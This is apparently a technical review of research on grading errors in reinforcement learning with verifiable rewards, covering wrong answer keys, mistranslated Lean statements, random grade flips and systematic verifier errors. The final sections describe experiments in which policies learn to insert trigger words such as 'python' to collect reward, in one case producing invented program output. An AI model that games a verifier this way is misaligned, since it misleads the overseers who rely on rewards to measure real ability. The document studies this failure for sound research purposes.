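The Qwen Team's judge applies a similar rule. Its second-best clarity rating allows missing details that an engineer could reasonably infer from context. The next rating down is for ambiguous requests, where it is unclear what would count as a solution.

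A filter that kept only tasks with fully explicit instructions could therefore remove useful practice in handling unclear requests. A policy trained only on detailed specifications might do well on benchmarks that also provide them but still struggle with ordinary requests. The Qwen Team's three benchmarks might not reveal this weakness, because they measure software repairs, not how well an agent handles an unclear request.

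If only the user has the missing information, the agent should be trained to ask for it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies 700 underspecified software tasks in which an agent can question a simulated user before starting work. It estimates which kinds of information are most closely associated with success and examines which questions users can answer, then trains agents to ask useful ones. The tests can stay strict in this setting because the agent can learn the requirement by asking a good question. Without a user to answer, the same tests would penalize the agent for failing to guess the requirement.

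### Writing the task and its checks together

Tasks made from pull requests often go wrong because the description and the tests serve different purposes. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by starting from a rubric, a list of things a web application should do, such as opening a panel after a click. The same rubric guides both task writing and grading. An application that runs gets a reward between 0.2 and 1, depending on how many requirements it violates and how seriously. One that fails to run gets 0.1, and one with invalid code or the wrong format gets 0.

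Jin and colleagues trained Ling-3.0-Flash, a model that uses 5.1 billion of its 124 billion parameters for each token. Its score on MiniAppBench, a benchmark of interactive web applications, rose by 14.4 points to 41.25%. The shared rubric may not account for all of this gain, because the method also directed the training signal towards the parts of the code that seemed responsible for each fault.

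Basing the instructions and the tests on the same rubric makes it less likely that the tests will require something the instructions omit. But if the rubric's author forgot a requirement, the instructions and the tests will agree and both will fall short of what the user wanted.

### Formal proofs have an exact checker

Formal mathematics is an extreme case of this problem. In Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. If it accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's basic axioms. But someone first has to translate the problem from ordinary language into Lean, and the kernel can't check whether the translation is right. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey that considered RLVR almost immune to reward hacking because a policy can't trick a compiler or a proof checker, but that reasoning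 doesn't rule out translation errors.

Small differences in meaning can ruin a translation. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0 and (2 − 3) + 3 equals 3. The familiar rule (a − b) + b = a is therefore false for these numbers. Lean also defines division by zero as zero, so x ÷ x = 1 fails when x is 0.

Translation errors can make a task either harder or easier. Leaving out an assumption can make a theorem false, so that no proof exists. Leaving out part of the conclusion makes the theorem easier to prove. If the assumptions contradict each other, every conclusion follows from them and the proof is trivial.

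In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five Lean benchmarks and their later versions, 13 datasets in all. The checks produced 4,833 findings across 10,318 problems. Many findings are warnings about possible hazards, such as a division with no guarantee that the divisor isn't zero. One problem can trigger several warnings, and the same problem can appear in several datasets, so these figures don't show that almost half the problems are wrong.

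Lean confirmed 398 of the findings as real faults, such as counterexamples or contradictory assumptions. About half of these seem to come from one benchmark, ProverBench, in which 199 findings concern statements that Lean is set to accept without proof. A prover could "solve" such a problem by citing the statement itself.

Faults that require mathematical judgment are harder to count. One of the paper's own examples is an exercise about vector spaces whose Lean version omits the condition that the space is finite-dimensional. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that the theorem needs this condition, but it also holds in infinite-dimensional spaces, because every subspace there has a complement. The Lean version is therefore a true theorem that is more general than the exercise.

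Faulty statements can raise or lower scores. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove, the number solved rose from zero to three for a model with 7 billion parameters and from zero to two for one with 8 billion. In another benchmark, ProofNet, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the pass rates. If a benchmark contains both kinds of fault, the errors can partly cancel out and leave a plausible score.

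A weak formal statement can make an open problem look solved. An AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof of the Lean translation of Problem 124, from a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Until then, nobody had noticed that the translation was weaker than what Erdős intended.

### Can anyone tell whether a translation is right?

Automatic checks can catch statements that are false or trivial, but they miss most other errors. In *ProofPatch* (2026), such checks flagged 47 statements for having a counterexample or contradictory assumptions, and only two were false alarms. But the checks found only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful statements. The rest were true and consistent but about the wrong thing, which no check could detect from the Lean code alone.

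A machine-translated statement can be proved in Lean and still misrepresent the original problem. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examined 314 such statements that Lean had proved and estimated that only about 43% were faithful. The estimate is rough because it relies on 45 examples labelled by one person. In one case, the problem's answer was 129, but the translation stated only that some number greater than 125 equals 129.

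Language models can compare the Lean code with the original problem, but they raise many false alarms. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for errors of meaning, it found 91% of them, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Human reviewers miss errors too. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a majority accepted at least three translations that Lean later showed to be unfaithful.

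A failed proof attempt can also mean either that the statement is faulty or that it is too hard for the model. *MathlibLemma* (2026) asked experts to try to prove a sample of machine-generated statements that models had not solved. The experts proved many of them, so those statements were sound but too hard for the models. Others lacked conditions that mathematicians usually take for granted. Deleting every unsolved statement would therefore remove valuable hard problems along with the faulty ones.

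### Did mistranslated problems still help AlphaProof?

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, trained on about 80 million Lean statements that a language model had translated from about 1 million problems, with many different translations of each problem (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). Experts judged the translator correct on 60% of 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, including 81% of the algebra problems but only 33% of those in combinatorics. If 40% of the whole training set were wrong, about 32 million statements would be mistranslated, though most of the training problems may have been easier to translate.

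Hubert and colleagues argue that every statement was useful for training, however inaccurate the translation, because AlphaProof could try to prove it or disprove it. The training system worked as follows:

1. It chose a statement and randomly told AlphaProof to prove or disprove it.
2. AlphaProof searched for a proof of the statement or of its negation, and Lean checked each step.
3. The 3-billion-parameter network learned from successful proofs and disproofs. Failed attempts didn't affect it.
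4. The system stopped using statements once AlphaProof had disproved them. It gave lower priority to statements that AlphaProof proved repeatedly or repeatedly failed to settle.

This procedure limits the damage from each type of translation error. If a missing assumption makes a statement false, AlphaProof can learn from disproving it. If the statement is trivial, AlphaProof soon proves it several times in a row and moves on. If the translation is a different theorem, proving it is still valid practice. The main drawback is the computing time AlphaProof spends on statements from which it learns little.

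The results fit this account. As training went on, AlphaProof proved or disproved a growing share of the statements, and its scores rose on held-out problems that people had translated. Disproving statements also helped at the 2024 Olympiad. For each problem that asked for an answer, another model suggested 500 candidates, and AlphaProof ruled out 99% of the wrong ones for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for a third.

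AlphaProof improved greatly despite training on many bad translations, but Hubert and colleagues don't compare this with training on accurate translations alone. Their results therefore don't show whether accurate translations would have helped more. Some developers do filter for accuracy. *Goedel-Prover* (2025) describes testing translated statements for faithfulness and completeness before training. *Aristotle* (2025) describes filtering out trivial proofs, as well as formal proofs that didn't match the ordinary written proof when the data included one. These systems differ from AlphaProof in too many other ways for their scores to show which approach is better.

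AlphaProof could tolerate bad translations of problems into Lean because it worked only from the Lean statement, and the kernel checked its proofs against that same statement. A coding agent works from a written request, but hidden tests decide its reward. AlphaProof could also earn a reward by disproving a false statement, whereas a coding agent usually can't earn one by showing that the tests contradict the request.

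## How much do wrong answer keys and random grading errors hurt?

Unlike Lean's kernel, most verifiers also grade some answers incorrectly. Random errors mostly slow learning down, and some models still learn despite a surprising number of them. A wrong answer key harms learning differently, because it makes the verifier reject the right answer every time the task comes up.

### How random errors shrink the signal

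Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong response with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b, regardless of the task or what the response looks like. A correct response then earns 1 − b on average, and a wrong one earns a. With perfect grading, the difference between them would be 1. With these errors, it is

J = 1 − a − b

If the policy's pass rate is p, the average reward is a + Jp. Subtracting this average gives a correct response an advantage of J(1 − p) and a wrong one an advantage of −Jp. Without errors, the advantages would be 1 − p and −p, so random errors multiply both by J.

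With the earlier example's error rates of 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, a policy that solves a task a quarter of the time gets an average reward of 0.8 for correct responses, 0.1 for wrong ones, and 0.275 overall. The advantages are therefore 0.525 for correct responses and −0.175 for wrong ones, which are 70% of the error-free values of 0.75 and −0.25.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which grading errors change. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses then becomes J divided by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. The table applies this formula to three verifiers, all with J = 0.7, and gives each gap as a share of the gap that perfect grading would produce in a large group.

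| Verifier errors | Pass rate 1% | Pass rate 50% | Pass rate 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% false positives | 15% | 73% | 84% |
| 30% false negatives | 84% | 73% | 15% |
| 10% false positives, 20% false negatives | 23% | 70% | 17% |

Verifiers with the same J can therefore do very different amounts of harm, depending on how hard the task is. The policy succeeds about once in 100 attempts at the hardest task, but a verifier with a 30% false positive rate also accepts about 30 wrong responses, so the one real success hardly stands out. False negatives do similar harm on very easy tasks, where the few real failures are mixed in with correct responses that the verifier rejected.

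### Slower learning, or none

Rad and colleagues use this result to predict how the pass rate on a task changes during training. In the simplest version of their model, with one kind of correct solution and one kind of wrong solution,

speed of change in p = learning rate × (J ÷ standard deviation) × [p(1 − p)]²

As long as the policy sometimes passes and sometimes fails, every factor on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines which way the pass rate moves. If J is positive, the pass rate climbs towards 1. If J is zero, the pass rate has no tendency to move either way. If J is negative, the verifier is more likely to reward a wrong response than a correct one, and the pass rate falls towards 0. Rad and colleagues describe the positive case as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors delay the final result without changing it.

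One experiment tested the effect of grading errors by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems and flipping grades at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 updates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the held-out problems on the first attempt.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
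| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Training clearly switched from helping to hurting once the verifier became worse than chance. The model still learned something from a verifier that wrongly rejected 70% of correct programs, but it nearly lost its ability to write correct programs when trained with one only slightly worse than chance. The length limit may have caused part of that collapse, because responses that exceeded it got no reward.

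False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. Task difficulty is a better explanation for this than the one the paper gives. For a task with a 12.8% pass rate, the formula for the advantage gap leaves 52% of the signal at a 70% false negative rate and 23% at a 70% false positive rate. The paper connects the difference to how quickly the last mistakes disappear near the end of training, but in its own formulas only false negatives slow that stage, which would make them the more harmful error.

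The experiment provides less support for the claim that errors don't change the final result, because training stopped after two passes through the data, when the run with J = 0.7 was still 2.2 points behind. Rad and colleagues leave open whether it would have caught up. In their theory, a lower J does reduce the final pass rate when training includes a penalty for drifting from the reference model, because the pass rate settles where the reward and the penalty balance.

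Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by El Mansouri and colleagues that used such a penalty and a fixed training length, without clipping. Random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the score under noise by about 6 points, so the training setup explains some of the damage.

Weak tests can still leave J well above zero, because a suite that accepts some wrong solutions may accept correct ones more often. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found no sign that training amplified the errors of such suites.

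### Flipping every grade on a question

The most quoted evidence that models tolerate noise comes from a maths experiment. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 problems, with four rollouts each, and swapped passes and failures on a random share of the problems. Flipping 40% of the problems makes a and b both 0.4, so J is only 0.2. The model's best score on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under clean grading. At 50%, where J is zero, training collapsed.

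This tolerance looks less remarkable given another of their experiments, which rewarded the model for using phrases such as "First, I need to" and never checked its answers. The model's score rose from 5% to a peak of 70.2%, then fell because it began to reconsider its work until it ran out of space. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on correct grading. Clean grading reached a score only 5.6 points above that peak, and flipping the grades on 40% of the problems removed 3.8 of those points.

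Lv and colleagues conclude that the model could already reason and that training mainly brought out this ability. That fits their results for Qwen2.5-3B, which also learned with 40% flips, though more slowly. But Llama-3.1-8B's MATH-500 score fell to zero with 30% flips, even though J was still 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning. PPO may have contributed, because it doesn't compare rollouts only with others on the same problem. If a model fails all four attempts at a problem, as a weaker model would more often, and the grades are then flipped, PPO can reinforce all four, while GRPO would learn nothing from them.

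Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar test with GRPO on code. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems, with 16 rollouts per problem, and used the share of tests passed as the reward. To flip a group, they reversed every test result for all 16 rollouts. The next table compares the best held-out scores with those from clean training, averaged over three to six runs.

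| Groups flipped | J | Change in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | −0.6 | −2.6 to +1.4 |
| 20% | 0.6 | −0.4 | −2.0 to +1.2 |
| 30% | 0.4 | −2.1 | −3.7 to −0.4 |
| 40% | 0.2 | −8.3 | −13.7 to −3.0 |
| 50% | 0 | −30.1 | −48.1 to −12.2 |

At error rates up to 20%, the losses are too small to distinguish from chance, though the intervals don't rule out a loss of two points or more. The intervals also don't include the uncertainty from having only 90 problems in the held-out set. Even at a 50% error rate, the best score was 59.9, compared with 48.7 before training. The researchers never flipped the penalty for leaving out a code block, so the model could still learn to format its answers.

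In GRPO, flipping every grade in a group reverses the sign of each advantage without changing its size. If 20% of groups are flipped, 80% of updates push in the right direction and 20% push equally hard in the wrong one, so on average 60% of the signal remains. This calculation is exact before clipping for groups in which every response contains a code block.

Grading errors seem to do more harm when they hit single rollouts than when they hit whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues flipped the grades of 10% of rollouts individually, Qwen3-8B's best score was 86.4, compared with 89.1 for whole-group flips and 90.0 for clean training. The corresponding scores for GLM4-9B were 86.6, 90.0 and 90.5. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite and left out single-rollout errors because they thought these would only slow learning slightly.

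They may have been wrong because the two kinds of flip have different effects when the policy solves a problem every time. Flipping the whole group then produces 16 identical grades and no update. Flipping rollouts individually at a rate of 10% gives at least one false failure in 81% of groups. A lone false failure among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of −3.87, which pushes the policy strongly away from a correct solution. Most of the results for individual flips come from one or two runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

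### A wrong key makes the same mistake every time

Neither experiment tested errors that persist each time a problem repeats. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up. Lv and colleagues reported 150 training steps with batches of 128. That covers at most 19,200 of their 57,000 problems, so few problems can have appeared twice.

A wrong answer key is wrong in the same way on every attempt. Suppose the answer to a problem is 12 but the key lists 15. Every correct response fails, so the false negative rate is 100%. If 30% of the wrong responses give 15, the false positive rate is 30% and J is 1 − 0.3 − 1 = −0.3. Training on the problem then makes 15 more likely. If no response gives 15, J is zero and the problem only wastes computing time. The damage therefore depends on whether the key matches a mistake the policy tends to make.

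An average over the dataset hides this difference. If 10% of the keys are wrong, J is 1 on nine tenths of the problems and zero or negative on the rest, yet the verifier as a whole may have a J of nearly 0.9, which looks harmless.

### Training on keys that are really wrong

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that many answer keys were right in a dataset where every key was supposed to be wrong. Shao and colleagues had earlier trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on that dataset, and its MATH-500 score came within 5 points of the score it reached when trained on correct keys. Their result had seemed to show that training on only wrong keys hardly mattered.

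The keys were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself that an automatic check had marked as incorrect. Some problems had several valid answers, and the original key listed only one. In other cases, the check failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. Zhu and Kang cleaned the dataset in four steps:

1. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem.
2. A symbolic checker removed "wrong" keys that matched any of these answers.
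3. GPT-5 looked for further matches that the checker had missed because of their format.
4. The researchers inspected samples of 100 by hand and revised GPT-5's instructions when they found errors. The last sample contained none.

The process removed 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 problems with wrong keys. If GPT-5 Pro sometimes listed a wrong answer as valid, that only made the dataset slightly smaller.

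Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per problem. When every key was wrong, accuracy was 9.0 points lower than with clean keys on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another set of competition problems. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, which requires no answer key.

Averaged over the benchmarks, the loss grew from 1.5 points when 10% of keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all were. The trend supports Zhu and Kang's conclusion that no level of error is safe, but a loss of 1.5 points is small for benchmarks of this size, since AIME 2024 and 2025 have only 60 problems in total. Replacing a correct key with a wrong one both removes a useful task and adds a harmful one. A run on only the correctly labelled problems would show how much of the loss comes from each effect.

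The problem was not visible in the training reward. The model earned on average 149% more reward on the wrong keys than on the clean ones, because the wrong keys were answers it already tended to give. Its responses also became shorter and less varied. The trained model scored slightly above the starting model with one attempt but up to 6.1 points below it with several. Zhu and Kang describe this as a confirmation bias loop, in which training rewards the model's existing mistakes and does little to encourage other solutions.

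Keys chosen at random from 1 to 1,000 did even more damage, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting model. This is surprising because such keys should rarely match any response and so should produce few updates. One possible explanation is that a single chance match among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of +3.87, so almost all the learning would come from chance matches.

### Errors in a real dataset

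Artificially wrong keys may not resemble the mistakes people make, so Zhu and Kang also studied BIRD, a dataset for turning plain-English questions into database queries. For a random sample of 600 training examples, one researcher proposed corrections, a second checked them, and a third settled disagreements. They corrected 372 examples, or 62%.

Training on the corrected version of the 600 examples instead of the original raised the accuracy of five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, by 5.7 to 12.1 points on a benchmark whose own errors other researchers had already fixed. This is the strongest evidence that bad keys matter in practice, because the errors are real, the result holds for all five models, and some of them are far larger than those in most RLVR studies. It doesn't show how much the errors in a typical dataset would lower accuracy, because few developers would knowingly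 train on data that is 62% wrong.

Changing the training algorithm didn't make up for wrong keys. Zhu and Kang tried five other methods, including Dr. GRPO and DAPO, on maths data with half the keys wrong. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained with clean keys, and none was consistently better than ordinary GRPO trained with the same wrong keys. DAPO's filter can't help much here, because a wrong key that matches a common mistake produces groups in which some answers are marked right and others wrong, and the filter keeps those groups.

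### Why did random rewards improve some models?

Random rewards can raise a model's accuracy even though they have a J of zero and carry no information about correctness. Gupta and Joshi report that when Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

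Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how much an update can usefully change a word's probability. A typical limit on increases is a fifth. A word with a probability of 0.9 never reaches that limit, because probabilities can't exceed 1, but a word at 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. Clipping can therefore favour what the model already tends to write, even when the rewards are random. In Qwen2.5-Math, this can strengthen a habit of reasoning in a style that resembles computer code, which happens to help the model with maths.

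*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the improvement to contamination, meaning that the test problems were already in the model's training data. The main evidence, reported by Gupta and Joshi, is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems word for word when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On new problems that could not have been in the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The study also found that an unfamiliar prompt format probably lowered the model's starting score, so some of the improvement could come from getting used to the format.

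The third explanation is that strong models of any family can benefit from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) calculates that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a learning signal, and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family. It argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the model's responses are. It also argues that its training data was not contaminated, because the datasets aren't listed among the published training sources for Qwen2.5-Math. That is weaker evidence than the completion test, since such lists can be incomplete, and it doesn't rule out that the model remembered the test problems.

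The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | When random rewards should help | When the gain should disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | When the model's usual habits suit the task | When the trainer turns clipping off |
| Contamination | When the model has seen the test problems | On problems written after the model's training |
| Model strength | When the model is already capable, in any family | In weak models |

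The gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, which is newer than the models, as we would expect if the models had seen the older test problems in training. But AIME problems are also harder than most of MATH-500, so a habit that helps with easier problems might not help there, even without contamination. The coding habits of Qwen2.5-Math alone don't easily explain the gains in other model families.

In a later experiment, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens instead of maths problems. One version placed each string inside an instruction to solve a maths problem, and the other used the string alone. The results differed sharply between the two versions, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Neither version contained a real problem or a meaningful reward, so the instruction must have made the difference.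 The paper interprets this to mean that the prompt brings out useful behaviour the model already has, which random updates sometimes strengthen. This supports the idea of hidden ability, but it doesn't rule out that the model does better on test problems it remembers.

The causes are still disputed and may well differ between models. Even so, a Qwen2.5 model's improvement on MATH-500 is poor evidence that the grading was good, unless the same model improves less when trained with random or format-only rewards.

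### Correcting for known error rates

If a trainer knows a and b, it can adjust the rewards so that random errors cancel out on average:

corrected reward = (observed reward − a) ÷ (1 − a − b)

If a verifier passes 10% of wrong responses and fails 20% of correct ones, the corrected reward is 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29, for a pass and −0.1 ÷ 0.7, or about −0.14, for a failure. A correct response passes 80% of the time, so it earns an average of 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or about 1. A wrong response earns an average of 0. These averages match the rewards a perfect verifier would give.

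The correction magnifies random variation when J is small. At a J of 0.1, it multiplies every reward difference by ten. It also has no effect if the trainer applies it before GRPO normalizes the rewards, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation undo any shift or change of scale. The trainer has to apply it to the advantages after normalization instead.

Gupta and Joshi describe a second method, forward correction, by Cai and colleagues. It needs only the false negative rate, which a trainer can estimate by having a small model recheck about 10% of rejected responses. When the verifier wrongly rejected answers in certain formats, forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, Cai and colleagues' two corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues used labelled examples to estimate their reward models' error rates,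 then gained up to 6.7 points on maths with a similar correction.

In Zhu and Kang's maths experiment, forward correction didn't consistently beat ordinary GRPO when some answer keys were wrong. This was true even though they gave it the true share of wrong keys, which a developer would not normally know. On the database task, models trained with forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on corrected examples.

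A correction based on an overall error rate still gives a pass more reward than a failure, so on the problem whose key wrongly lists 15, it still rewards 15 more than the correct answer, 12. Random errors average out because 12 passes on most other attempts, but with a wrong key it never passes. To fix the update, the trainer would have to reverse the grades on this problem and leave the others alone, and an overall error rate doesn't show which problems need reversing.

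### Why both conclusions can hold

Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference between the two sets of findings to the type of error. Plesner et al. and Lv et al. studied random flips, while Zhu and Kang studied wrong answer keys that matched the model's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang likewise object that random flips poorly imitate rule-based verifiers, which make the same errors repeatedly.

Wrong keys were not always more harmful than random flips, so the type of error doesn't fully explain the losses. At 10%, the measured losses were similar: 0.6 points for whole-group flips on code and 1.5 points for wrong keys on maths. At 50%, random flips stopped models from learning to solve the tasks, while the methods that Zhu and Kang tested with wrong keys lost 3.1 to 7.3 points. The formula for J accounts for this difference, because random flips at 50% remove the average signal from every problem,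 but when half of the keys are wrong, the other half of the problems are still graded perfectly.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. A model that improves from 5% to 72% looks robust compared with its starting point, but much less so compared with a model that gets no information about correctness. Zhu and Kang compared their results with those from training with clean keys and with a format reward, which made the same kind of loss look more serious.

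Extra rollouts can make up for random grading errors as long as J is above zero and no strong penalty constrains the policy. But when a problem's answer key matches a common mistake, extra rollouts make the policy more likely to repeat that mistake.

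## When do grading errors stall or ruin training?

Random grading errors mostly slow training, because nothing the policy does makes them more or less likely. Errors that depend on a response's content are more dangerous. Once the policy finds a behaviour that the verifier wrongly rewards, training makes it more common, and progress can stop or reverse.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

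If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong responses at random, every wrong response has the same chance of a reward, and the policy can't improve that chance. Now suppose the verifier accepts a wrong response only if it contains a certain phrase, and 10% of wrong responses do. The false positive rate is still 10%, but a response with the phrase always earns a reward. Training can teach the policy to use the phrase in every response, which raises the false positive rate to 100% and lowers J, a measure of how well the verifier separates correct responses from wrong ones, from 0.9 to zero.

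Researchers call a grading error systematic if it depends on a property of the task or the response. A wrong answer key is one example. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

### Planting errors in an exact verifier

Egashira and colleagues compared the two kinds of error in their arithmetic experiments, with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They planted one type of error at a time in the verifier. Each of the 500 training steps used four rollouts on each of 64 new problems. The runs had four kinds of outcome:

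- **Ideal:** the verifier makes almost no errors, and accuracy rises to about 90%.
- **Delayed:** the oracle reward rises more slowly but ends near the ideal level.
- **Plateau:** the oracle reward rises and then settles well below the ideal level.
- **Collapse:** the oracle reward eventually falls, often to almost nothing.

The table shows accuracy on new problems after training. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 20.6% and OLMo3-7B scored 16.2%.

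| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delayed |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delayed |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delayed |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
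| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Rejecting half of the correct answers at random left OLMo3-7B 13.5 points behind when training ended, so "delayed" understates the harm in that case. The pattern is otherwise clear, and it held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

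Systematic false negatives did little lasting damage because the policy learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. At first, nearly all correct answers were in English, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then rose. A policy can't avoid false negatives this way if the verifier rejects every answer to a certain kind of problem.

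The plateaus come from a lack of mixed groups, meaning groups with both passing and failing rollouts. When the verifier accepted near misses, the false positive rate reached almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every rollout then passed, so the policy had little to learn from. It had learned to get close to the right number, and an exact answer earned no more reward than a close one.

### Why one word stalled training and another ruined it

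The words "Certainly" and "python" earned the same reward, but the policy mostly worked through the sum correctly after opening with "Certainly", whereas with "python" it produced the invented program output described earlier. Qwen's accuracy fell from 20.6% at the start to 0.6% at the end, so training destroyed an ability the model already had.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger. They compute each response's advantage using correct grades and then average over the responses that contain the trigger:

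conditional advantage of *t* = mean oracle advantage of the responses containing *t*

In the earlier group of eight rollouts with two successes, each correct answer had an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer had an advantage of −0.58. If a phrase appears in both correct answers and one wrong answer, its conditional advantage is (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58) ÷ 3, or about +0.96. If a phrase appears only in wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

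The other factor is the initial trigger frequency, the share of responses that contain the trigger before training. To study both, Egashira and colleagues chose 51 three-word phrases that OLMo3-7B already used in 5% to 15% of its responses. They trained a separate model for each phrase, with a verifier that accepted any response containing it. Four of the phrases show the range of results:

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final oracle reward |
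|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases associated with correct work led to plateaus whether they were common or rare. For phrases associated with wrong answers, the outcome depended on how common the phrase was. The policy stopped using "let me verify" and learned the sums almost normally, but with "reason step by" it ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering.

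Gupta and Joshi summarise this as a rule that the drop in accuracy tracks conditional advantage multiplied by frequency. Egashira and colleagues don't give such a rule, and these four phrases don't follow it. The product is positive for the two phrases that caused plateaus, slightly negative for "let me verify", which did no harm, and more negative for "reason step by", which ruined training.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, offer a theory that fits better. Let q be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. They prove that q grows when

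leakage + q × D > 0

Leakage is positive if learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones also makes the model favour wrongly accepted responses over correct ones. D, which is never negative, measures how much the weight changes that would make correct responses more likely differ from those that would make wrongly accepted responses more likely. If leakage is negative, the errors spread only when q is already large enough.

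The simplest case is a policy with one weight for each of three responses: a correct one, a wrongly accepted one and a rejected one. Leakage is then −1 and D is 2, so the wrongly accepted response gains on the correct one only if q is above one half. Both earn full reward, and the more common one grows faster. In a language model, different responses share weights, so the threshold will differ. The theory also assumes a verifier with no false negatives and plain gradient ascent instead of GRPO. Even so, it explains why a harmful trigger can fade when it is rare and take over when it is common.

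Even the "rare" phrases in the phrase experiment appeared in about one response in twenty, so the experiment can't show how often a policy will discover a trigger that it almost never produces at first.

### The starting error rate predicts little

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by only 3.4 points, while accepting those that contained a particular word ruined training, even though few responses contained it at first. A more accurate verifier can even lead to a worse outcome. Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepted near misses so that it accepted them only on one side of the right answer. This version made fewer errors at the start but left both models less accurate, especially OLMo3-7B. The one-sided error probably taught the policy to give answers that were too high or too low.

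How often a trigger earns a reward also matters. When "python" earned one only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely, and Qwen began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the word and learned almost normally. A simple explanation is that correct answers still earned a reward every time, so they were rewarded more reliably than the trigger, which isn't true when the trigger is always rewarded. Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the result to a low conditional advantage, but that can't be right, because conditional advantage depends on the correct grades and not on how often the trigger is rewarded.

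The same verifier can also ruin training for one model and not for another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the word "python" during training, so the planted error had no effect on it. But accepting near misses, which only stalled the other two models, made this one collapse at almost every tolerance the researchers tried. They suggest that the model could already produce near misses, so rewarding them did not push it to improve.

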